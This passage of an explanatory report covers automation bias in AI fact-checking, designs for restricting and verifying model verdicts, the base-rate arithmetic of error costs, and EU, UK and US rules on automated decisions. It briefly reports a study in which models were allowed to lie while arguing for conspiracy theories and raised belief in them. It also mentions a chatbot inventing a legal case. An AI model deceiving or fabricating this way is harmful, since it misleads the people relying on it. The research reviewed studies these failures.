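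Newer software makes far fewer mistakes of this kind, but people still follow the ones it makes. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point. Trust fell slightly less when it correctly called a false headline false, perhaps because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with. Calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, raising trust by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in another. The chatbot's politics made little difference.

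Abstentions also affected readers' trust. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines by about half a point, but its effect on true headlines was inconsistent, lowering trust in one experiment and raising it slightly in the other. With ChatGPT 3.5, uncertain answers had made false headlines more believable. Readers may take an abstention as a hint about the claim.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told leading models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them, and allowed the models to lie. The models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, though later corrections reversed the increase. A second, accurate check can therefore undo some of the harm, but only if the reader sees it.

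People may also check an answer in a way that can't expose the error. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. But some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, as Steven Schwartz did with the case it had invented. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

### Rejecting correct verdicts

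Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured how often people use incorrect verdicts and how often they fail to use correct ones. They gave 208 people eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and let them either use each verdict or ask for more research. People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

Suppose reviewers like these received 100 verdicts, of which ten were wrong. They would let about four wrong verdicts through and send about 24 correct ones for more research. Extra research is a milder mistake than rejecting a correct verdict outright, but it still takes time. In an office, more than four wrong verdicts might get through, because half of the verdicts in the experiment were wrong, which gave people more reason for caution than a system that is nearly always right would.

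A single visible error can also put someone off a useful tool. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied 22 people checking data-driven articles with an automatic checker, and one of them stopped using it for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict. The checker was usually right, but it almost never answered "unverifiable", even for a claim the researchers had chosen because nobody could verify it. Participants gave that answer in three of their five verdicts on the claim.

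### Showing evidence and withholding the verdict

Of the remedies researchers have tested, showing people the evidence has the best record. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while listing sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

Few people click links. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed them between 10% and 28% of the time. In their own study, which put two evidence documents inside the checking screen, 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Written explanations made people less likely to open everything. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

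The researchers removed source names from the evidence so that people would not judge it by reputation, but some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability instead. Even a passage with an impossible confidence interval could seem more reliable to them because it contained statistics.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of what to show people and what to withhold. They ran a Google DeepMind fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence from a set written by the Gemini chatbot. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the model's confidence. Online participants then judged 280 sentences on which confidence was low, with either no help or one of nine kinds of help.

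People's overall accuracy improved significantly only when they saw the search results and word-for-word quotations the model had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. With this help, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the model's hidden verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached about 85% where the model was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided reviewers where it was wrong.

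Withholding the verdict can make people too cautious. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. They accepted more answers when they also had an AI explanation, and fewer when they had retrieved passages. The passages may not always have contained enough to settle the question, and people seem to have preferred to reject the answer when they did not.

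### Both sides, confidence scores and a first judgement

Showing people arguments for and against a claim reduces automation bias but loses much of the benefit of a correct verdict. In Si and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy by 21 points over a single explanation when the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the verdict was right. At those rates, it improves average accuracy only if more than 40% of verdicts are wrong, and nobody should use a system with that error rate. Jain and colleagues tested a one-round debate between two AI arguments, which neither misled people nor helped them. A model can argue well for a false claim, so readers still have to check which side has its facts right.

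Showing a confidence score did little good. In Jain and colleagues' study, the scores were fairly accurate, but when a verdict was wrong, people who saw it with a score did significantly worse than unaided people. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. But a low-certainty verdict can be right. The model correctly rated as false the claim that a windmill could never generate the energy invested in building it, with a certainty of only 31%.

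Another proposal is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But in experiments by Danry and colleagues and by He and colleagues, all participants rated each statement first, and wrong verdicts still swayed them. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the first rating, so wrong verdicts might have swayed people more without it.

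### Professionals, time and authority to overrule

Most of these participants were members of the public, and professionals may be harder to mislead. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the software showed only a wrong label, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the online participants 76%, so expertise helped only a little. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations helped lay people identify false information but did not help journalists.

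Judges look much less prone to automation bias. The review *Man and machine* (2026) finds little sign that they over-rely on risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the scores. In one study, the scores' influence declined over time.

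This is reassuring about judges' independence, but a judge can check a verdict on a citation by looking it up, unlike a forecast about a person. Overruling software also doesn't necessarily mean catching its errors. In one study of 62 judges, some improved on the algorithm by overruling it and others did worse. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of misconduct. Some laws require that a person have the authority to overrule a system, but this helps only if that person has better information.

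Officials with the authority to correct errors have still left them in place. In Michigan, staff took part in thousands of the fraud findings that the state later reversed. Lack of time may be one reason. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes debt cases in Los Angeles, which creditors usually win because the defendant never replies. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files averaging 55 pages. The researchers' trained law students took 14 minutes. They found that, of 188 judgments the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% should have been for less money. The court had reviewed these cases without AI, so human reviewers can miss many errors even when AI hasn't misled them.

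Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that gives a verdict on each requirement and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the file. In a test with 66 law students, those using it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those working without it. In other experiments, seeing verdicts had misled people. One likely reason for the better result here is that all the evidence was in one file and a highlighted passage is quick to check. The gains were largest on requirements that would otherwise have required a long search.

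More time may not help if the reviewer has nothing useful to read. Si and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long people spent on a claim and whether they got it right.

### What fact-checkers want an explanation to show

The ten fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed for their 2025 paper wanted to be able to repeat a check themselves. An explanation should therefore list the sources the system consulted, the search terms it used and why it selected each piece of evidence. It should also point to the exact passage or video frames behind the verdict. The fact-checkers preferred original documents and datasets, whereas automated systems often rely on news articles and Wikipedia.

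The fact-checkers found confidence scores of little use without an explanation. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted a system to show why a claim was doubtful, for example that a report's author had often had papers retracted, and said that a percentage alone would make him more sceptical. An explanation should also identify missing information, so that the fact-checker knows which expert to call.

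They did not want a technical account of the model. One recalled a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not follow. She would have preferred a description of steps a journalist might take, such as searching a year of someone's posts and filtering them by keyword.

A list of searches and quotations is also safer than a written account of the model's reasoning, because a reader can repeat the searches. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Their assistant selects and verifies quotations before writing an explanation based on them.

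In their 2026 experiment, Warren and colleagues found that people given explanations of uncertainty in words were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than people given ordinary explanations or none. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory. However, the participants were not professional fact-checkers, and a stronger model might have explained the uncertainty more clearly.

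### When people and software did better together

Jain and colleagues cite a review which found that people and AI working together often do worse than one of them alone. Their own experiment is an exception. On all 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%.

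The researchers therefore let the model decide the high-confidence sentences and gave the other 280 to people. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the model's search results and quotations. The confidence score worked better for choosing which claims people should review than as advice to the reviewers. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose a cut-off that performed best on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. The method also needed several people per sentence, which few offices could afford.

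The benefit of showing evidence did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of participants, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy per person on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, with 90.3% accuracy.

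Even the best arrangement left about 168 sentences wrongly judged. Judging from the published percentages, roughly 125 of these were high-confidence sentences, which no person had reviewed.

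## When could a verdict be acted on by itself?

Jain and colleagues might not have benefited from having people review the high-confidence sentences too, since the model was more accurate than the people overall. That review would also have been very expensive, and in practice, claims often go unchecked without an automated verdict.

### What goes unchecked

Human fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people doubt. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* cites an estimate that the world's roughly 400 fact-checking organisations publish about 110,000 checks a year. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok about in early 2026. Volunteers had written no Community Note on 84.4% of them, and X displayed a note on only 3.3%. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) also found little overlap between the posts people question and the posts that get notes,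 and concluded that demand for checking exceeds supply.

Human checks also tend to arrive late. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* cites research showing that false information can reach peak visibility within 72 seconds and gets 95% of its views within a day. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. When X displayed a note on the same posts, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok.

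Human fact-checking rarely gives readers confirmation that a doubted claim is true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes vouching for posts in Wack and Warren's study, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear beneath posts. Only 8% of verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". A chatbot answers whatever people ask, so it can reassure someone who doubts an accurate post.

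Thwaites and Watkins, in *The Future of Fact-Checking*, make the philosophical case for software that flags or removes false claims almost instantly. They argue that a false claim does harm by spoiling people's reasoning, apart from any physical danger it creates. Physical danger can't be the whole reason to act against false claims, they say, because true claims can lead to injuries too. For example, a father who wants to protect his children reads that seat belts are dangerous for them and stops using the belts. He reasons sensibly from what he believes, but the false belief defeats his goal. Thwaites and Watkins add that false claims help powerful people exploit those who trust them, and cite the more than $250 million that people gave to legal funds after Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election.

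Thwaites and Watkins also consider an objection based on John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. If software removed nearly every falsehood, people would believe whatever remained without knowing why it was true, and might give up a true belief when it was first challenged. They reply that software should flag only high-stakes claims and should show its evidence, so that readers could not treat an unflagged claim as proven. But readers seem to do so anyway. In an experiment that Wack and Warren cite, labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Flagging only high-stakes claims also concentrates the software's mistakes on the claims where a wrong flag is likely to do the most damage.

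Automated checks are better than sceptics might expect. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compared 1,614 AI-written Community Notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, and raters on the left and right also preferred them on average. These ratings measure helpfulness, not accuracy, and volunteers still decided which notes X displayed. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

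### Chatbots compared with professional fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand compared chatbots' replies on X in 2025 with professional fact-checkers' ratings of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren report newer figures from Renault and colleagues, covering 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

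So Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did. That is impressive, but it is a weak reason to act on its verdicts. If professionals agree on only 59% of posts, many posts have no settled answer for a chatbot to match. The figure also doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts they both rated, so at least one of them must have been wrong each time.

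Some of Grok's successes also depended on human work. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how people used Grok during that year's Middle East conflict. Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, a problem that DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had also reported. In other cases it answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers, who had presumably checked the material first.

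*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models needed selected evidence to be reliable, even when they could reason at length and search the web. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* explains that each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which is harder than separating true from false.

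Someone deciding whether to act on a "false" verdict needs to know how often such verdicts are right, and agreement rates don't measure that. Wack and Warren's comparison with Perplexity comes closer. Perplexity agreed with 79.8% of Grok's "false" verdicts that it could resolve. If Perplexity were always right, about one in five of those verdicts would be wrong, but Perplexity makes mistakes too.

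### The cost of each error

Whether one wrong verdict in five is acceptable depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, given that the system has marked it "refuted". Acting on the verdict, for instance by deleting the claim, does harm only if the claim is true. Its expected cost is therefore (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the claim alone does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost of that is p × M, where M is the cost of a missed falsehood. Acting is the cheaper choice when

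p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss do equal harm, the threshold for acting on a "refuted" verdict alone is a 50% chance that it is right. If a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 90%. A system whose "refuted" verdicts are right 80% of the time meets the threshold only where a false alarm does less than four times as much harm as a miss.

F has to include harm to other people. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked cheap to the department that ran it because most of the harm from its false alarms fell on the people it wrongly accused. A false alarm can also do damage before anyone officially acts on it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft Community Note that wrongly disputed a video of a "No Kings" protest. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz used it as the basis for a post he later deleted, and people accused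 the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation.

A third option is to have a person review the claim. Suppose a false alarm costs £900, a miss £100 and a reliable human review £20, and let p be the probability that the claim is false. Acting on "refuted" without review makes sense only if p is at least 97.8%, because below that the expected cost of a false alarm exceeds £20. Leaving the claim alone makes sense only if p is at most 20%. Between those values, a person should review it. At these error costs, a review that costs more than £90 is never worth paying for, which is the strongest economic argument for acting on verdicts alone.

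### The effect of the base rate

A system's accuracy does not by itself determine p, which also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are false. Suppose a system catches 90% of false claims and clears 95% of true ones. If b is the base rate, then

p = 0.90b / (0.90b + 0.05(1 − b))

If 500 of 1,000 claims are false, the system correctly flags 450 of them and wrongly flags 25 true ones, so about 95% of its "refuted" verdicts are right. If only 50 are false, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags about 48 true ones, so only 49% of its "refuted" verdicts are right.

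| Share of claims that are false | "Refuted" verdicts that are right | "Supported" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |

This system can reach a 90% bar only if at least a third of the claims it checks are false. If one claim in twenty is false, it would have to clear about 99.5% of true claims, instead of 95%, to reach the same bar.

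It is sensible to accept a "supported" verdict when the remaining chance that the claim is false is below the same threshold, F / (F + M). If passing a wrong drug dose is 99 times as bad as querying a right one, that chance must be below 1%. The system in the table meets this standard when one dose in twenty is wrong, but not when one in ten is. In the first case, it does so mostly because 95% of the doses were right before anyone checked them.

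Test results can mislead because benchmarks often contain a higher share of false claims than the material people check. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) found that supported claims greatly outnumbered unsupported ones in AI-written answers about the news. Its test set was built with 20% unsupported claims, which is a good way to measure whether a judge can recognise both kinds. But a "false" verdict would be right more often in that test than in the models' original answers.

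### Restricting what the system can decide

One way to raise p is to leave less of the decision to the model. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that listens to a traffic stop and checks what people say about the law. It searches 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas statutes, plus 22 summaries of federal court rulings, and gives a small language model the five most relevant rules. The model restates the claim as a plain rule, picks one of the five rules, or none, quotes the deciding words, and reports whether the claim matches the rule it picked. Ordinary code then turns that answer into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". The model cannot cite a rule it was not given, and if it cites none, the verdict is "not covered".

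On 141 test claims, CLAIMGATE was right 80.1% of the time and made five serious errors, calling a true claim false or a false one true. The same model made 20 such errors without the rules and 13 when it had the rules but chose the verdict itself. Ten of those 13 were true claims that the model called false, mostly claims with a word such as "can't" or "only". When the model matches two plain statements, it doesn't have to untangle a double negative.

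The tradeoff was lower coverage: CLAIMGATE gave a definite verdict on 72% of the claims and caught only 39 of the 59 that contradicted the law. A model twice the size was more accurate overall, at 83.0%, but it abstained less and made 13 serious errors, so choosing a system by its accuracy could mean choosing the more dangerous one.

In the published counts, 39 of CLAIMGATE's 40 "contradicted" verdicts were right, as were 58 of its 62 "supported" ones. But about 42% of the test claims were false. If only 5% had been false, about 70% of the "contradicted" verdicts would have been right, compared with about 21% for the version in which the model chose the verdict itself. The 70% estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how often true claims are labelled "contradicted", which happened only once among the 66 true claims tested.

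Some of the remaining errors were basic. CLAIMGATE marked "the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30" as supported while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. It also marked "you can't arrest me over a seatbelt ticket" as supported, citing a case that holds the opposite. The developers wrote the test claims themselves, and real roadside speech would be messier. They warn that a wrong verdict could escalate a traffic stop.

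The method also carried over to allergies. On 148 claims, CLAIMGATE was 87.8% accurate and made five serious errors, while the model without the official guidance made 20. In many of those 20 errors, the model called a claim false when it correctly stated recent guidance, such as a 2023 change to the advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergy.

Abstention alone does not make a system safe or useful. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, GPT-4o was the most accurate of five older models, at 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. A buyer who sees only the accuracy figure would not know that someone else has to handle nearly half the claims.

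### Matching numbers exactly

A stricter approach has a separate program, rather than the language model, make the comparison. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes this for chatbots that quote official statistics. The chatbot attaches a reference to a database record to each figure it writes. The program then compares the figure with the record and displays a "verified" mark only if they match under a stated rule, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal place. Every other number stays unmarked.

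Suppose the record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. A chatbot that writes 6% gets no mark under a one-decimal rule, but gets one if the rule allows rounding to a whole number. Solatorio proves that a figure can receive the mark only if it matches the record it refers to. The chatbot can't fake the mark by writing "verified" in its text, because the display program decides where marks appear.

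The proof shows only that two numbers match. If a chatbot wrote that Indonesia grew by 5.7% and attached the Philippine record, the comparison as Solatorio defines it would succeed, although a reader who opened the source details could see the mistake. NHS England's figure with the miscounted working days would also have earned a mark. Solatorio says that the method does not establish that the data are true or the reasoning sound. The method also misses any number the chatbot gives without a reference, so coverage depends on how reliably the model follows the format.

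*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) extends exact checking to calculations from company accounts. American companies file accounts with a machine-readable label on each figure. For a question such as Apple's operating expenses in 2025, a language model proposes which figures and formula to use. VeriFin takes the values from the filing ($34,550 million for research and $27,601 million for selling and administration), confirms the formula from a documented source, and tests whether the answer equals $62,151 million. It abstains if it cannot establish a figure or the formula.

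VeriFin never accepted an answer known to be wrong in tests on six models' answers to three sets of questions. Of Qwen3-30B's answers, an ordinary AI judge accepted 166 right ones and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right ones and no wrong ones. VeriFin's coverage ranged from 49% to 100% of the questions. In two of the 18 combinations of model and question set, it accepted only ten answers, too few to rule out a substantial error rate.

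VeriFin's rejections are much less reliable than its acceptances, and they show the base-rate effect in real data. On the largest set, 600 questions, the weak model Qwen2.5-7B got most questions wrong, and about 87% of VeriFin's rejections were right. GPT-5.5 got only three wrong. VeriFin rejected those three along with 37 correct answers, so only 3 of its 40 rejections were right. Its rejections were less reliable for GPT-5.5 only because that model gave so few wrong answers. VeriFin was far less likely to reject a correct answer from GPT-5.5 (about 6%) than one from Qwen2.5-7B (about 68%).

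GPT-5.5's unchecked answers were right 99.5% of the time. For someone using those answers, VeriFin is worth having only if stopping one wrong answer justifies rejecting about 12 right ones. Some of the wrong rejections happened because VeriFin misread the question. For example, its arithmetic was exact when it rejected a correct figure for the 2025 financial year, but it had compared the figure with data for 2026.

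### Sending uncertain cases to people

A system can also act on the decisions it is confident about and send the rest to a person. *Verdict* (Chouhan and Perry, 2026) tests this on routine office decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice or how urgent a security alert is. Its model gives a probability for each possible answer, and the office uses past cases to choose a threshold above which the software acts alone. An office could route claims in the same way, although the model is not a fact-checker.

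With a target of 90% accuracy, the model could handle between 62% and 71% of decisions by itself, depending on the training run. Its accuracy on new cases was close to the target, at between 89.4% and 92.2%. But each case involved five decisions, and all five met the confidence threshold in only 19% to 27% of cases, so a person would still have had to open roughly three cases in four. The reference answers came from a small AI model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

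The same arithmetic applies to a document with many claims. If a citation checker is right about each citation 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all 30 citations in a brief only about 74% of the time. The second figure probably matters more to a court that receives the brief.

### Can software replace the expert?

All these designs depend on somebody having prepared a reliable body of rules or figures. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) is more ambitious and argues that software can verify complex technical claims for analysts who know nothing about the subject. The system's AI agents break a paper into separate claims, compare each with the paper's own evidence, search for studies that confirm or contradict it, and look into the authors' commercial interests.

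Du and colleagues, who had no expertise in quantum computing, tried AutoVerifier on a 2025 paper from the company Kipu Quantum. The paper claimed that the company's method on a quantum computer solved certain problems faster than ordinary software. AutoVerifier concluded that the paper had not established this advantage. The abstract promised an improvement of "several orders of magnitude" without supporting data. A reported 80-fold speed-up was a single outlier, and typical gains were five to seven times. All six authors worked for the company, which sells the method.

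A careful outsider could confirm each of these findings by reading the paper and some company records, so they are a real success for the approach. But the most damaging technical evidence came from researchers at D-Wave, a competitor, who had replaced the quantum step with a simple classical one and got solutions of comparable quality. Their paper was one of three published rebuttals among AutoVerifier's 11 sources. The software found and organised what specialists had already worked out, and it might have reached a much weaker conclusion a few months earlier, before they had published.

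This is also a single case, which Du and colleagues picked because the claim was contested. It cannot show how often AutoVerifier would reject a sound paper, and the analysts could not have told if one of its technical explanations was wrong. Du and colleagues go well beyond this evidence when they say the system can "reliably" evaluate new technologies. A fair test would include papers that experts consider sound and new papers that nobody has yet rebutted.

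### When acting alone is defensible

A verdict is best suited to being acted on alone when it concerns a narrow claim that a complete record can settle, such as whether a quotation appears word for word in a decision or whether a figure matches the cited table. The claim must have one meaning, and the software must be able to abstain. The office using it must also treat an abstention as no verdict. If it treats "not covered" as "false", or silence from the person concerned as an admission, it loses the protection that abstaining was meant to provide.

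The office also needs error rates for its own kind of material and for the exact version of the system it uses. In *@Grok Is This True?*, versions of Grok accessed through the developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Full Fact could not tell which versions of the chatbots people were using in apps or online. A convincing test would also have to be much larger than CLAIMGATE's legal test, which had 66 true claims. To be about 95% sure that a system wrongly flags fewer than one true claim in 200, an office would have to test it on about 600 true claims and get no false alarms.

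Once the system is running, somebody should check a random sample of the verdicts it acts on, including the "supported" ones. Without this check, the office won't notice if the share of false claims changes, as it did between Qwen2.5-7B's answers and GPT-5.5's.

Even with these precautions, a verdict alone should not settle whether someone committed fraud, what dose a patient takes or whether a court hears an argument. A mistake in any of these decisions is serious and hard to undo, so a system would need to be more reliable than any described here has been shown to be.

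An office can often act on less reliable verdicts if it chooses a milder action. Suppose that deleting a true sentence does nine times as much harm as leaving a false one in, while sending an automatic message asking the author to check a true sentence does half as much harm as leaving a false one in. "Refuted" verdicts would then need to be right at least 90% of the time to justify deletion, but only 33% of the time to justify the message. A system whose "refuted" verdicts are right 49% of the time is far too unreliable to delete anything, but it can reasonably send the message without a person's approval.

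## What do laws and court rules require?

An automatic message asking an author to check a sentence is unlikely to break any law. But if an office rejects someone's benefit application because of the same software's output, it may owe that person an explanation and a hearing, and in the EU it may have had no right to decide that way. The relevant rules cover automated decisions, AI systems or expert evidence in general, and were not written specifically for claim verification. None of them sets a maximum error rate, and several depend on how much weight somebody gave the software's output.

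### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds companies and public bodies that process personal data. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

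In the leading case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

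In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated profiling. On its effect, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

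The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have decided nothing and so would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person never objects. A national law that authorises automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods and measures to keep the risk of error low. This requirement is the closest Article 22 comes to a standard of accuracy, but it does not set an acceptable level of error.

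Someone who thinks an organisation has broken Article 22 can complain to a data protection authority, as OQ did, and challenge the authority's decision in court. They can also sue for compensation. The GDPR has applied since 2018. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

### Would a verdict count as a decision?

Article 22 may cover verdicts, even though a credit score predicts how a person will behave and a verdict concerns whether a statement agrees with evidence. The article covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that other kinds of processing count too. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle the point, because the scoring was profiling and the judges didn't need to decide whether other processing counts.

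Article 22 applies only if the verdict involves personal data, such as an applicant's statement "I have lived in this city since 2021". It does not protect people who lose out because a ministry acted on a wrong verdict about the claim "Unemployment fell in 2024", since that claim is not personal data about anyone.

How much the official relied on the verdict is harder to determine. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for academic writing on constitutional law, the SCHUFA ruling rested on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. By the same reasoning, a verdict probably counts as the decision if officials reject nearly every application that contains a "refuted" statement, but probably doesn't if they often read the file and disagree.

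A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether officials are reviewing a tool's verdicts or just approving them, though. Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time. An official who carefully reads every file will agree with about 98% of its verdicts, while a colleague who reads none will approve them all. The more accurate the tool, the harder it is to tell the two officials apart from their decisions. A court would need to know what the officials looked at and how long they took.

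It may also matter who runs the software. SCHUFA was a separate company supplying many banks. A company that sold verdicts on applicants' statements to many public offices would be in a similar position and might need its own legal basis under Article 22. If an office runs the tool itself, the gap that worried the CJEU does not arise, because the same organisation produces the verdict and makes the decision. A court could then ask whether the official played a real part in the rejection.

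### The United Kingdom's rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The section has been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and does not apply to decisions made before then. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts the new rules among the most material departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

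British organisations can now use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. An office that wanted software alone to reject disability benefit claims would normally need either the claimants' explicit consent or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

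The Act treats a decision as made solely by software when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording usefully covers an official who approves a list without reading it, but the Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is little help with a verdict that may not involve profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so a future government could tighten the test or make it ineffective.

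The same section has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. An officer with an "approve" button has that opportunity, even if they never open a file. The police come under the "meaningful" test. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

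The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its guidance about these rules on 31 March 2026.

### The "principal basis" test in American agencies

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how they may use AI. Its current memorandum, M-25-21, dates from 3 April 2025, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI laws and policies. It replaced one from the Biden administration.

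M-25-21 puts its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on a person's civil rights or privacy; on access to housing, credit, employment or government services; on health and safety; or on critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Because the output need not be the sole basis, an official who gave equal weight to a verdict and an interview could still be making high-impact use of the tool. As worded, this test is wider than Article 22's "solely".

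Some uses of AI, including screening job applicants, are presumed to be high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, explains how an agency can rebut the presumption. The agency itself must determine that the use does not fit the definition, and an official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing.

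OPM has also explained what counts as relying on an output. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that AI may extract and summarise information from an applicant's documents without becoming a principal basis, as long as the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials merely ratify the output without that review, it is a principal basis and the use is high-impact. OPM wrote this for federal hiring only, but it closely fits claim verification and is the clearest official statement about nominal review in the rules discussed here.

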